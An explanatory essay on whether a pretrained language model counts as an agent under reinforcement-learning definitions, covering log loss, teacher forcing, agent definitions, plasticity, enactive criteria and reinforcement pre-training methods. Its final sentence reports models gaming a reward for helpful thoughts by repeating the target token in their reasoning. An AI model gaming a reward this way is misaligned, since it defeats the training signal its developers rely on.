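# Does a Pretrained Language Model Count as an Agent in Reinforcement Learning?

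## Next-token prediction and three definitions of an agent

A large language model is a neural network that takes text as input and outputs probabilities for what comes next. In the first stage of training, called pretraining, developers train it only to make these predictions, using an enormous quantity of existing text. Reinforcement learning is a separate branch of machine learning. It studies systems, called *agents*, that act, observe the results and receive a numerical reward. A pretrained model has never received a reward, but a program can use its predictions to produce text that answers a customer or runs a command on a computer. Whether the model is an agent in the reinforcement learning sense depends on the definition, and researchers in the field use at least three.

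### What a base model computes

A *base model* is a language model after next-token pretraining and before any instruction tuning (training on examples of requests and good replies) or reward-based training. Each model has a fixed vocabulary of tokens, which are words, fragments of words or punctuation marks. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues, 2026) describes an openly released model with a vocabulary of 200,000 tokens. Given the tokens x₁ to xₜ₋₁, the network's only output is the conditional distribution p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁), which assigns a probability to every token in the vocabulary, with the probabilities summing to one.

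Training scores the distribution by *log loss*, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token. With base-2 logarithms, the loss is measured in bits, and each halving of the probability adds one bit. Suppose the training text is "the cat sat" and each word is one token.

| Input | Actual next token | Probability given to it | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| (start of text) | the | 1/4 | 2 bits |
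| the | cat | 1/8 | 3 bits |
| the cat | sat | 1/2 | 1 bit |

The total is 6 bits, or 2 bits per token. Multiplying the three probabilities gives 1/64, the probability of the whole text under the model, and −log₂(1/64) is also 6. The training algorithm adjusts the network's weights to reduce the loss on such text. If the probability of "cat" after "the" rises from 1/8 to 1/4, the loss on that token falls by one bit.

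Suppose that after "the" the model had given "dog" a probability of 1/2. Its most probable continuation was wrong, as the 3 bits for "cat" reflect, but the input at the third position is still "the cat". In this arrangement, called *teacher forcing*, the model makes each prediction from the real preceding text and never from its own output. A bad prediction adds bits but has no other effect, so the rest of the document is the same whatever the model predicted.

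Writing text is a separate step. A program draws one token from the distribution, appends it to the input, runs the network again and repeats. The resulting text is called a *rollout*. Here "dog" would come up half the time, and the network would then have to continue from "the dog", whatever the original document contained. Log loss does not determine how the program should draw tokens. *Not All Synthetic Data Is Yours to Learn From* (2026) sampled whole corpora from base models straight after pretraining, with no prompt beyond the marker that opens a document, at temperatures of 0.75, 1.0 and 1.25. A temperature of 1.0 leaves the model's probabilities unchanged, a lower one favours the likely tokens, and a higher one flattens the distribution. One set of weights therefore yields several ways of writing, and any behaviour requires both the network and a sampling rule.

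### The reinforcement learning loop

Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's *Reinforcement Learning* (2nd ed., 2018), the field's standard textbook, describes how an agent and its environment interact in the chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes*. At each time step t, the agent receives a state Sₜ, a description of the current situation, and selects an action Aₜ. One step later, the environment returns a reward Rₜ₊₁, a single number, and a new state Sₜ₊₁. The record of the interaction is S₀, A₀, R₁, S₁, A₁, R₂ and so on. The function p(s′, r | s, a) gives the probability of each next state and reward, given the current state and action, and describes the environment completely. When the agent sees only part of the situation, researchers call what it receives an observation instead of a state, and the agent may need its whole *history*, the sequence of past actions and observations, to choose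 well. A *policy* is a function from histories (or states) to probabilities over actions.

The agent should maximise the expected *return*, which in the simplest case is the sum of all rewards from now to the end of the task. Sutton and Barto illustrate how this differs from maximising immediate reward with a robot that collects empty cans. Its battery is either high or low. It can search for cans, wait for someone to bring one, or, when the battery is low, recharge. The reward is +1 for each can, −3 for running flat and needing rescue, and 0 for recharging. A robot that considered only its next reward would never recharge, provided that waiting brings in any cans. But recharging returns the battery to high, where the robot can search without risk, so it may well be the best move over a longer run. The robot's actions change the situations in which it acts later, whereas a model's predictions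 under teacher forcing never affect the inputs for its later predictions.

The textbook defines the agent as the "learner and decision maker." Everything the agent interacts with is the environment, which produces rewards that the agent tries to maximise over time through its choice of actions. Sutton and Barto treat anything the agent cannot change arbitrarily as part of the environment, so a robot's motors usually belong to the environment, and the computation of reward always does. They add that the line between agent and environment can fall in different places for different purposes.

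### Three definitions

*A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Precup and colleagues, 2023) gives the most permissive definition. It begins with an interface, which consists of a set of at least two actions and a set of at least one observation. An environment is a function that takes a history and an action and returns probabilities over observations. Definition 2.4 makes an agent a function λ : H → Δ(A), where H is the set of histories and Δ(A) is the set of probability distributions over actions. Such a function is a history-based policy, and Abel and colleagues accept that "there is no real distinction between an agent and a policy". Under this *policy definition*, anything that maps histories to action probabilities is an agent.

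Definition 2.4 does not involve reward. The paper introduces reward three definitions later as a function of actions and observations, and leaves open whether that function is inside or outside the agent. A designer chooses the best agent by comparing the performance of candidates. The definition covers systems that learn as well as systems that never change. Even a program that revises itself after every reward is, from the outside, a function from everything that has happened so far to probabilities over the next action.

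Sutton and Barto's wording is narrower. They describe the agent as the learner and decision maker, and combining this with what they write about reward gives the *learning definition*: an agent is a decision maker that learns from the consequences of its actions, signalled by reward. This leaves unclear whether a system that has learned and then stopped, such as a Go program after its last training game, still counts as an agent.

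*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) supplies the third definition, the *goal definition*, under which an agent is a system with the capacity to "steer outcomes toward a goal". Following earlier work by the philosopher Xabier Barandiaran and others, the paper breaks this capacity into four conditions: the system has a boundary that separates it from its surroundings, it is the source of its own actions, it has a goal or norm, and it adapts what it does to that goal. None of the conditions concerns where the goal came from, so a history of reward is unnecessary. The paper's main thesis, though, is that whether a system meets any of the four conditions depends on a prior choice, called a reference frame, and this makes the definition hard to apply. For example, a fixed policy is adaptive if any change of output with input counts as adaptation, but not if adaptation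 requires the response to the same input to change.

The three definitions classify versions of the can-collecting robot differently. A version that picks its actions by rolling dice is an agent under the policy definition only. Another version follows an engineer's rule to search when the battery is high and recharge when it is low. It has learned nothing, but most observers would grant that it has the goal of collecting cans, so it meets both the policy and goal definitions. A version that revises its own rule after each can and each rescue meets all three. A base model differs from all of these robots in that it has learned a great deal, but not from the consequences of anything it did.

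The field has not settled which definition is right. In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) observe that any researcher can name a standard mathematical model of an environment, the Markov decision process, which is the formal version of the loop above. However, they write, "we lack a canonical formal model of an agent". They argue that a popular learning algorithm can't fill this gap, because it is one instance of what might drive an agent and not a general account of what an agent is. They blame a habit of modelling problems in detail and treating the agent as merely the means of solving them. David Abel is also the first author of the 2023 paper with the one-line definition, so he evidently did not consider the matter closed by that definition.

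Later work has not settled the definition of an agent either. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) describes the field's standard view of the agent as a goal-directed system that maximises a scalar reward, and argues that an evolutionary explanation alone cannot capture what defines an agent. *World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems* (Baltieri, Torresan and colleagues, 2026) does offer what it calls a canonical agent model. The model describes the *agent channel*, the way actions depend on observations, and groups together all histories after which the system would behave identically whatever it observed from then on. It includes neither reward nor learning, so it is closest to the policy definition. It is slightly stricter, though, because the interface must have at least two possible observations. This excludes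 a system whose input never varies, which Abel and colleagues (2023) count as an agent.

### The model in question and its training text

Almost nobody talks to a base model. Most laboratories apply instruction tuning and reinforcement learning from human feedback before they release a model's weights, according to VentureBeat's *Arcee's U.S.-made open source Trinity Large and 10T checkpoint offer rare look*. The deployed assistants of 2026 have had reward-based *post-training* (training after pretraining). For example, *Stabilizing On-Policy Targeted Guidance in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Frans, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports that the company Cursor used a version of the paper's reward-based method for its coding model, Composer 2.5. Such products have received rewards for their own outputs, so they fit the learning definition fairly easily, but it is harder to say whether the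 base models underneath them are agents.

Usage of the term "base model" varies. Frans and colleagues use it for whatever model reinforcement learning starts from, which in work on agents has generally already been through supervised fine-tuning on tool use. Three checkpoints that Arcee AI released from one training run of Trinity Large show the range. Arcee AI describes Trinity-Large-TrueBase as a snapshot after 10 trillion tokens with no instruction data. Trinity-Large-Base is the full pretrained model after 17 trillion tokens, and Trinity-Large-Preview is a lightly post-trained chat model. Arcee AI's announcement, *Trinity Large*, describes TrueBase as what "many would consider a true base model". VentureBeat explains that the earlier snapshot is purer because developers typically introduce instruction data in the later phases of pretraining.

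Even a model trained only to predict the next token is no longer a model of human writing alone. Sirovatka and colleagues report that the data firm DatologyAI generated more than 8 trillion tokens of synthetic text for the Trinity models, mostly by having language models rephrase web pages, some of them as question-and-answer pairs. If all of it went into Trinity Large's 20-trillion-token training mix, it made up around two fifths of that mix. Other developers use less synthetic text, but *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data* (2026) lists several recent models with hundreds of billions of synthetic tokens in their pretraining data. *It's All Training* (2026) presents an entirely synthetic corpus of almost 80 billion tokens meant for every stage of training. Its introduction also mentions laboratories that add reasoning traces from models such as DeepSeek's R1 to their pretraining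 mixes. R1 acquired its reasoning through reinforcement learning, so a base model trained on those traces imitates a system that learned from reward.

Model-written text also enters training data unintentionally, through web crawls. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) estimates that about one in four crawlable pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026, after correcting for detection software errors. Pew Research Center's *How much of the internet is written with AI* (2026) covers only English-language pages. The Next Web (2026) reports that Pew's figure for all pages in the July 2026 sample was roughly 10%. Pew found 35% among pages with a publication date after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, but warns that dated pages are not a random subset of the web. These estimates differ too much to combine, and none gives the share in an actual training corpus,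 because developers filter what they crawl. A tenth looks like a cautious lower bound for the material before filtering.

None of this changes the training signal. Text generated by another model, or by an earlier version of the same one, is fixed before training begins, and teacher forcing uses it like any other document.

Until recently, transcripts of agents at work, with their tool calls and the results, were scarce. Pretraining corpora usually contain almost none, according to *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026), by Singhal, Jennings and colleagues at NVIDIA. Developers now add them in a stage between pretraining and post-training called midtraining. In NVIDIA's recipe, transcripts make up 10% of the blend, with about 39 billion distinct tokens from over a million task attempts. *MidTool* (2026), a recipe for tool use, sets aside 9%. In NVIDIA's tests, adding transcripts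 improved performance on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software. When Singhal and colleagues gave three versions of a model identical fine-tuning, the version without midtraining solved 59.7% of the tasks, the version with midtraining but no transcripts solved 60.5%, and the version with both solved 63.5%.

Singhal and colleagues also leave the tools' replies out of the loss. The replies stay in the input, but the model is trained to predict only what the agent wrote, because training on the replies as well gave worse results after fine-tuning. Ordinary pretraining has no such mask, so it would train the model to predict both the agent's text and the tools' replies. In the terms of Baltieri and colleagues, the mask narrows the target from the joint record of agent and environment to the agent channel alone.

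A midtrained checkpoint has still received no reward, and its own outputs have not affected its training text. The NVIDIA team discarded attempts that were unfinished or had found the solution by a shortcut, so a judgement about outcomes shaped what the model imitates, but other systems produced those outcomes. The model is a borderline base model because a tenth of its training blend has the form of instruction-tuning data, so a checkpoint like TrueBase is a cleaner test case.

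## A sampled language model as a policy

A base model such as TrueBase already maps histories to action probabilities, as the definition of a policy requires. What counts as an action or an observation depends on how finely one divides the text.

### Tokens, tool calls and messages

Researchers who apply reinforcement learning to language models often start from the *token-level decision process*, which *Hista and Numca* (2026) sets out. The state is the prompt plus everything the model has generated so far. An action is the choice of one token from the vocabulary. The transition appends that token to the text with probability 1, and the episode ends when the model produces an end token or reaches a maximum length. A reward arrives only at the end. A base model has no such reward, but the definition of a policy does not require one, and the rest of the process applies unchanged. *Inference-time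 Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering* (2026) describes a language model as a token-level policy π(aₜ | sₜ) that generates text by sampling.

After the prompt, the environment in this process only adds the model's own tokens to the text. This fits Abel and colleagues' (2023) definition, which requires only one possible observation. That observation could be just a signal that the token has arrived.

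Other researchers define actions as units larger than a token. *Stratagem* (2026), which trains models through games against themselves, treats a complete response as one action, partly because it is hard to tell which of thousands of tokens led to a reward at the end of a game. The policy over responses follows from the policy over tokens, because multiplying the probabilities of a response's tokens gives the probability of the response. A single question and answer then becomes what *SeeUPO* (2026) calls a contextual bandit, a problem with one situation, one choice and no later situations to affect. In a longer conversation, the other party's replies change the situation, so there are real transitions between situations.

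Tool use adds another kind of action. *Democratizing Tool Learning* (Tang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) divides the action set into replies to the user and tool calls. After each action, the user's next message or the tool's result is added to the text, and the model continues from there. The program that runs the tools and inserts their results is called a *harness* or *scaffold*. The division between replies and calls is a convenience, and *Self-Challenging Language Model Agents* (2025) treats even a conversation with a user as tool use.

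Suppose a user asks whether to take an umbrella in Seattle on April 18. The model writes a call to a weather service, the service returns "light rain, 52 °F", and the model recommends an umbrella. The call takes seven tokens, including the one that ends it, and the answer takes six.

| Scale | Actions | Observations |
|---|---|---|
| Single tokens | 13 tokens | the question; the forecast, after the seventh token; otherwise nothing new |
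| Tool calls and replies | the call, then the answer | the question, then the forecast |
| Messages to the user | the answer | the question |

If each token is treated as an action, twelve of the thirteen transitions only append the chosen token. In the seventh, the harness also appends the forecast. That transition is not deterministic, because the service might have returned something else.

When each action is a whole message, the weather service becomes part of the agent. The user sees only the question and the answer, so the policy depends on the service as well as the model. Suppose the model always calls the service, which reports rain with probability 0.7. The model then recommends an umbrella with probability 0.9 if the service reports rain and 0.1 if it doesn't. Given the question, the probability of a recommendation is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.66. If the service broke and always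 reported rain, that probability would rise to 0.9 with the same weights and sampling rule.

### Scoring text and sampling it

A model can process any amount of text without taking an action. *Flipping the Dialogue* (2025) trains models to write the user's side of a conversation and tests them partly by their *perplexity* on text that people wrote. Perplexity is 2 to the power of the average loss in bits per token, so if "the cat sat" has an average loss of 2 bits, its perplexity is 4. During this test, as in teacher forcing, the program always feeds in the person's next token, so nothing the model computes enters the text. The same models also generate user turns, and they take actions only when they do so.

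Taken literally, the 2023 definition covers idle weights too, because a function is an agent whether or not anyone draws an action from it. However, Abel and colleagues also define the *realizable histories* of an agent and an environment as those with a non-zero probability when the environment supplies the observations and the agent's own distribution supplies the actions. When a model scores a person's text, its distribution supplies no actions. The network alone describes how a system would behave, and a sampling loop is needed to produce the actions.

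During pretraining, the training process scores the model's predictions and then updates its weights, so the model emits no tokens. One could still call each prediction an action and the real next token the observation that follows, and this description fits the definition of a policy.

### What the definition lets in

The policy definition excludes very little. A thermostat meets it, even a broken one that never switches, and so does the can-collecting robot that rolls dice. The thermostat's observation is the room temperature, and its two actions are heating on and heating off.

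The policy definition doesn't require an agent to be competent either. Tang and colleagues tested Qwen3-8B-Base, a pretrained model, on the multi-turn tool-use part of the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard. The model scored 0.00 before reinforcement learning and 7.88 after, but it counts as an agent in both cases.

Abel, Bowling and colleagues (2025), in *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment*, suggest a stricter test. *Plasticity* is the influence of a system's observations on its actions, and *empowerment* is the influence of its actions on its later observations. They speculate that an input-output system is an agent if and only if both are above zero. A system's plasticity in a given environment is a sum over time steps, ∑ I(O₁, …, Oᵢ ; Aᵢ | A₁, …, Aᵢ₋₁). Each term is the number of bits by which the observations so far reduce the uncertainty about the current action, given the earlier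 actions. The dice-rolling robot has zero plasticity. The language model has one bit of plasticity if it always makes the same call to the weather service, the service reports rain or sun with equal probability, and the model recommends an umbrella exactly when the report is rain. For its empowerment to be above zero, its calls would have to vary and the reports would have to vary with them, as when the model sometimes looks up Phoenix instead.

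Predictions during pretraining fail this test. They have plasticity, because each one depends on the preceding text, but teacher forcing leaves them no empowerment.

Abel and colleagues show that every agent has zero plasticity in a deterministic environment, because observations that could not have been different carry no information. With a fixed prompt and no replies, the token-level environment is deterministic. A base model that writes a ten-page story from one prompt therefore has zero plasticity, however closely each sentence follows from the one before. The same model can pass the test if a reader keeps interrupting with unpredictable remarks that respond to the story. Under this definition, the result depends on the environment as much as on the weights. Abel and colleagues note that a variant could measure how observations influence a system's memory instead of its actions.

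### Both sides of the conversation

Even the stricter test does not distinguish an agent from its environment. Abel and colleagues define an environment as a function from histories to probabilities over observations, so swapping the sets of actions and observations turns every agent into an environment and every environment into an agent. They also prove that the agent's plasticity equals the environment's empowerment, and that the agent's empowerment equals the environment's plasticity. So whenever the model in the umbrella exchange passes the test, the weather service passes too.

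A language model can in practice act as either the agent or the environment, while for most systems swapping the two roles is only a formality. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026) gives base models a transcript of alternating user and assistant turns, without any instructions, and ends it with the label that opens the user's next turn. The model then writes that turn. *From Traces to Agentic Worlds* (2026) instead uses a prompt that begins "You are the environment", and the model must return what the real environment would, including errors. Tang and colleagues use one model with 8 billion parameters to generate the tasks, the user's messages, the tools' results and the grades. In one of their experiments, the agent being trained starts as another copy of the same model, Qwen3-8B.

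In that experiment, the prompts for the environment's copy of the model include the user's real goal, while the agent's copy receives only the conversation. Training on the grades changes only the agent's weights.

Ordinary pretraining creates no such difference. A base model trained on whole transcripts estimates the probability of the entire record, p(a₁, o₁, a₂, o₂, …), which is a product of terms for the actions and terms for the observations. The harness determines which parts of the record are sampled from the model and which come from the world. If it failed to stop the model after the seventh token of the umbrella exchange, the model would generate the forecast itself, making the forecast an action instead of an observation.

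Xu, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Shattering the Agent-Environment Interface for Fine-Tuning Inclusive Language Models*, go further and treat one pretrained model as policy, transition function and reward function at once. The policy is the usual one. The next state is the old text plus the chosen token, so the model can also act as the simulator and generate whole episodes by itself. The reward for each token is the logarithm of the probability the model gives it, R(s, a) = log π(a | s). With base-2 logarithms, the total reward for "the cat sat" is −6, the negative of the loss.

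The purpose was to simplify learning from human preferences. A person compares two sampled responses, A and B, and training moves the ratio π(A) / (π(A) + π(B)) toward the rate at which people prefer A. Reward and policy share weights, so each update changes both. Xu and colleagues tried this on a toy problem with two one-token responses. The pretrained model gave the responses probabilities of 0.77 and 0.23, and the target was 2/3 and 1/3. Their method converged on the target. A standard reinforcement learning method moved nearly all the probability to the more popular response, unless a strong penalty for departing from the pretrained model kept that response's probability near 0.77.

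This is a workable mathematical device, but it is weak evidence that a base model contains its own environment or pursues a reward. The transition function is trivial when the environment only appends tokens, and the model no longer supplies that function once a real weather service replies. A sampled model also does not maximise the log-probability reward. In the earlier example, the model gave "dog" a probability of 1/2 after "the", and "cat" 1/8. Always choosing "dog" would earn −1 at that step, whereas sampling at a temperature of 1.0 averages −1.4 at best. Sampling becomes optimal only if one adds a bonus for randomness equal to the policy's entropy, and with this much freedom in choosing the reward, one can fit a reward to almost any behaviour.

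### Where the agent ends

Papers on language model agents also differ on which parts belong to the agent. *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026) includes the prompts, tools, memory and control logic along with the model. Tang and colleagues put the tools in the environment, along with the users and the verifiers that grade the results. *SIA* (2026) lists even the grader, which computes the reward, as a component of the agent, although Sutton and Barto always place that computation outside the agent.

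In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel and colleagues argue that such choices are unavoidable because an observer must adopt a reference frame before judging any of their four conditions for agency. In their example for the boundary condition, a learning program processes its observations with a neural network. The agent could include the whole network and its random-number generator, or only the last few layers, with the earlier layers counted as part of the environment. This choice can change important quantities, including the optimal policy.

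There are at least four ways to draw the boundary of a deployed language model. If the system includes only the weights, it outputs a list of probabilities, and the random choice of a token happens outside it. If it also includes the sampler, it outputs tokens. Adding a fixed system prompt makes it a particular assistant, and two assistants with the same weights but different prompts are different agents. Adding the tools makes it the umbrella adviser whose policy changed when the weather service broke.

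*Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) argues that a bare model's answers about what it would do are poor evidence of how an agent built on it would behave, because the two differ in their inputs, outputs, interactions and internal processing. The paper describes its evidence for this as preliminary.

The source of action also depends on the frame. Abel and colleagues give the example of a wall that a wrecking ball knocks over. One could describe falling over as the wall's action, but the energy came from the ball and its operator. They draw on work by Kenton and colleagues (2023), who identify agents in causal models and acknowledge that the result depends on which variables the model includes. For example, three different diagrams of the call to the weather service can all be correct. In a diagram with only the question and the call, the question causes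 the call and the language model is just the link between them. If the diagram includes the random number that the sampler drew, part of the source lies in the sampler, because another number might have led to a guess instead of a call. If it includes the weights, part of the source lies in them, because another model's weights can also change the outcome.

Abel and colleagues anticipate the objection that their argument about boundaries is trivial, because a different boundary picks out a different system and two systems need not receive the same verdict. They respond by resting their case on all four conditions. They also acknowledge that they have no mathematical definition of a frame and no proof. Their description of the choice of frame as arbitrary seems too strong. An engineer who wants to know why umbrella recommendations have risen from 66% to 90% needs a boundary between the model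 and the weather service, because a frame without one would hide the cause. Abel and colleagues leave open how to choose a frame, but mention the philosopher Daniel Dennett's criterion of usefulness as one possibility.

### Conditions taken from living things

Some researchers reject this approach because it makes agency depend on an observer. *A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency* (2026) notes that when researchers model agents from outside, their interpretation can vary with the level of agency they assume. It looks instead for laws specific to the agent that help determine what the system does.

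*Enactive* cognitive scientists, who explain minds through the self-maintaining activity of living bodies, also look inside the system. The enactive critics of language models, like Abel and colleagues, start from Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde's 2009 account of agency, which requires individuality, normativity and interactional asymmetry. Barandiaran and Almendros apply these conditions to language models and conclude that the models are not autonomous agents. *Incorporating Machine-Others* (2026) adopts their conclusion.

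- **Individuality** requires a system to produce, or at least sustain, itself. A bacterium's metabolism makes the membrane that separates it from its surroundings. Engineers build a language model and keep it running, and its own operation leaves the weights unchanged.
- **Normativity** requires norms that arise from the system's own conditions of survival. Sugar is good for the bacterium because it keeps the bacterium alive. Developers choose a model's loss function, and a bad output does not threaten the model's existence.
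- **Interactional asymmetry** requires the system to be the source of its interaction with the environment. A model responds to prompts that come from elsewhere. Barandiaran and Almendros grant that it meets this condition in part, because the tokens it generates become input and so shape what it writes next.

These conditions exclude too much to serve as a test for agents in reinforcement learning. A Go program trained entirely by reward does not produce itself, and its reward comes from outside, so individuality and normativity rule out the field's standard examples along with the base model. Barandiaran and Almendros wrote them for a different purpose, and they allow that language models with suitable extensions might already deserve the name "autonomous agent" if it only means a system that completes series of tasks automatically. *Position* (2025), which warns against treating language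 model agents as normal agents, makes the broader claim that they struggle to satisfy any criteria of agency. The policy definition is a clear counterexample, since a sampled language model satisfies it.

Part of the enactive case also depends on where the agent's boundary is drawn. A conversation doesn't change the model's weights, but a harness with a memory can store notes that change what the system does next time. Self-production is harder to establish by widening the boundary. If the boundary includes the company that pays for the servers, it contains something that maintains itself, partly with money the model earns, but this makes the company the agent.

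The enactive argument is strongest on the question of boundaries. A bacterium makes its own membrane, so its boundary exists before any observer chooses one, whereas people choose every boundary around a language model. Abel and colleagues could reply that prioritizing self-made boundaries is itself a choice of frame. That reply is consistent, but it doesn't explain why people agree much more easily on the boundary of a bacterium than on that of a chatbot.

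## What the pretraining signal rewards

During pretraining, a program outside the model computes a single number after each prediction, the log loss, and adjusts the weights to reduce it. The learning definition requires reward, and base models are usually said to be trained without any. If log loss is a reward under another name, that description reflects the different terms used in two research fields more than a difference between their systems.

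### Log loss as a reward

Suppose a developer trained a model with an explicit reward. At each position in the training text, a program draws one token from the model's distribution. The reward is 1 if the draw matches the actual next token x and 0 if it doesn't, so the expected reward is p(x), the probability the model gives to x. *Policy gradient* methods, a family of reinforcement learning algorithms, change the weights in the direction that raises expected reward fastest. Here that direction is ∇p(x), the gradient of p(x) with respect to the weights. Training on log loss follows ∇ log p(x) instead. With natural logarithms, ∇ log p(x) = ∇p(x) / p(x), and therefore

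∇p(x) = p(x) · ∇ log p(x).

On average, the rewarded update points in the same direction as the log-loss update but is p(x) times the size. If p(x) = 0.1, the program draws x in one of ten attempts on average. That draw moves the weights by ∇ log p(x), and the other nine get no reward and leave the weights unchanged, so the average update is a tenth of the size. With log loss, every attempt produces the full update, because the training text supplies x.

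A reward of 1/p(x), which is 10 in this case, would make up the difference exactly. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) derive this reward in *Diversity or Precision?* and treat log loss as a special case of policy gradient. They also train models with a family of related rewards, in which the correct token earns 1/p(x) raised to the power (1 − p(x))^β. Setting β to 0 gives log loss. At p(x) = 0.5, the reward is 2 under log loss, 2.28 with β = −0.25 and 1.63 with β = 0.5. In models of up to 20 billion parameters, all the settings they tried reached similarly low perplexity. Pretraining with β = −0.25 made the distributions more peaked, and those models did better in later reinforcement learning.

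The log-loss gradient exactly equals the expected policy gradient when the reward is 1/p(x) for sampling the observed continuation x and 0 otherwise. This reward is unusual because it depends on the model's own probabilities. In Sutton and Barto's loop, the environment determines the reward for an action in a given state, whatever policy chose the action. The difference matters when the same context has more than one continuation. Suppose "cat" follows "the" in 70% of cases and "dog" follows it in the other 30%, and the model gives "cat" a probability of p and "dog" a probability of 1 − p. With a fixed reward of 1 for a match, the expected reward is 0.7p + 0.3(1 − p). This keeps rising until p reaches 1, so the best policy always picks "cat". With a reward of 1/p(x), the reward for matching "dog" grows as "dog" becomes less probable. The updates balance at p = 0.7, so log loss trains the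 model to match the true frequencies.

*Maximum likelihood* training, of which log-loss pretraining is an example, looks for the weights that make the observed data most probable. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) expresses its gradient as an infinite sum:

∇ log p = ∇pass@1 + ½ ∇pass@2 + ⅓ ∇pass@3 + …

Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k independent draws is correct. At p = 0.1, the terms are ∇p, 0.9 ∇p, 0.81 ∇p and so on, which add up to 10 ∇p. Training on expected reward keeps only the first term, so it gives less weight to cases where the model rarely succeeds.

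The paper is about problems such as mathematics questions, where a model can reach the right answer by many routes and nobody can calculate p directly. It regards reinforcement learning on such problems as a workaround and likelihood as the better objective. It proposes averaging the updates over the successful attempts instead of over all attempts. With N attempts per problem, this recovers the first N terms of the sum. In tests on mathematical reasoning, it made sampling repeated answers up to 20 times more efficient than it was with a standard method, given a perfect checker. On this view, the reward approximates the likelihood, so redescribing log loss as a reward doesn't show that pretraining was reinforcement learning.

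### Every prediction is a separate episode

Even a base model trained with the explicit 0-or-1 reward would lack most of the reinforcement learning loop. If the program draws "dog" after "the", the reward is 0, but the next context is still "the cat", as in ordinary teacher forcing. This makes the rewarded version only a contextual bandit. Wu and colleagues (2025) treat each token as a complete episode in their derivation, and their equations hold only if the reward depends on nothing beyond the current context and token.

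The can-collecting robot would learn badly under these conditions. If, after every move, a technician set it up in the next situation from another robot's logbook, the robot would never learn to recharge, because recharging earns 0 and the logbook determines the next battery level. Recharging has *instrumental value*, which is the value an output has because of what it makes possible later. An algorithm can learn that value only if the robot's moves affect what happens to it next.

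In full reinforcement learning on text, the algorithm multiplies the update for each token by the reward received from that token onward, so a success a thousand tokens later reinforces a good opening line. In pretraining, the model's prediction for a token affects only the loss on that token.

Who wrote the text also matters. *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (2025) describes reinforcement learning on language models as mostly like supervised learning, "with the catch" that the model under training generates the outputs. An experiment by Tan, Wang and colleagues in *From P(y|x) to P(y)* (2026) suggests that this difference has large effects. They sampled solutions to mathematics problems from the model Qwen3-4B, then removed the questions and adjusted the probability of the solutions alone, much as pretraining would treat a page of text. When they raised the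 probability of the model's own correct solutions, its performance eventually got worse. They cite earlier work in which the same objective succeeded on solutions written by a stronger teacher model.

Lowering the probability of incorrect solutions brought the model to 86% accuracy in a third of the steps that ordinary reinforcement learning needed, although its answers later grew too long for training to continue well. Pretraining has no equivalent update. The corpus contains no failed attempts by the model, and log loss lowers the probability of tokens other than the one in the text only because the probabilities must sum to one.

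### Reinforcement Pre-Training and its successors

*Reinforcement Pre-Training* (Dong, Dong and colleagues, 2025) attaches an explicit reward to next-token prediction. Given the beginning of a text, the model writes out a chain of reasoning and then predicts how the text continues. The reward is 1 if the prediction exactly matches the start of the real continuation and ends at a token boundary, and 0 otherwise. The model makes eight attempts for each context, and the algorithm reinforces those that did better than the rest.

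Dong and colleagues trained the model on 4,428 competition mathematics problems with their solutions, using only the tokens that a smaller model had identified as hard to predict. They then tested it on 200 held-out problems, at three levels of difficulty. The figures are the percentages of next tokens that each version predicted correctly.

| Version of the 14-billion-parameter model | Easy | Medium | Hard |
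|---|---|---|---|
| Before training, predicting directly | 41.60 | 29.46 | 20.43 |
| Before training, reasoning first | 3.31 | 1.66 | 1.41 |
| After training, reasoning first | 45.11 | 33.56 | 23.75 |

Much of the improvement from 3% to 45% must come from learning an unfamiliar task, since the same model could already predict 42% of the easy tokens directly. Compared with direct prediction, which is the fairer baseline, the trained model gains three to four percentage points and uses far more computation on each token. Training also raised the model's score from 68.9 to 71.1 on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning across many subjects, and from 51.2 to 56.3 on a separate set of mathematics questions. A copy that received ordinary next-token training on the same text fell to 10.7 on the mathematics questions.

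Reinforcement Pre-Training changes part of the answer to the bandit objection, because the model's prediction depends on the reasoning it writes first. The next document still doesn't depend on that prediction. A reasoning token earns no reward of its own and is useful only because it makes a correct prediction more likely. The model therefore learns the instrumental value of its outputs, although they affect nothing beyond its private reasoning.

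The name "reinforcement pre-training" is misleading, because Dong and colleagues started from a model already trained to imitate the reasoning of DeepSeek's R1. They leave training from an ordinary base model to future work. *Reinforcement Mid-Training* (Tian, Chen and colleagues, 2026) argues that the method belongs between pretraining and post-training. Its version uses the reward on a small selection of tokens and log loss on all the others. Part of the reward is for keeping the reasoning close to a target length, which shrinks from 800 tokens to 160 during training. The paper reports up to 65% better next-token performance than earlier methods, with about a fifth of the reasoning length.

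*RLP* (Hatamizadeh, Akter and colleagues, 2025) starts from a base model, Qwen3-1.7B-Base. The model writes a thought before a token of ordinary text, and the reward is the amount by which the thought raises the log probability of the real token. A slowly updated copy of the model provides the probability without the thought. If the real token is "cat", and its probability is 1/8 without the thought and 1/2 with it, the reward is 2 bits, using base-2 logarithms. The thought is the only action, because the method scores the real token under teacher forcing and the model doesn't choose it.

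Training on a billion tokens of input raised the model's average on a set of mathematics and science benchmarks from 30.3 to 36.0, while ordinary pretraining on the same tokens raised it only to 30.9. The advantage remained after identical post-training, with averages of 42.5 and 39.9. However, models can exploit a reward for helpful thoughts. Dong and colleagues criticise an earlier method of this type because models could earn reward by repeating the target token in their reasoning.

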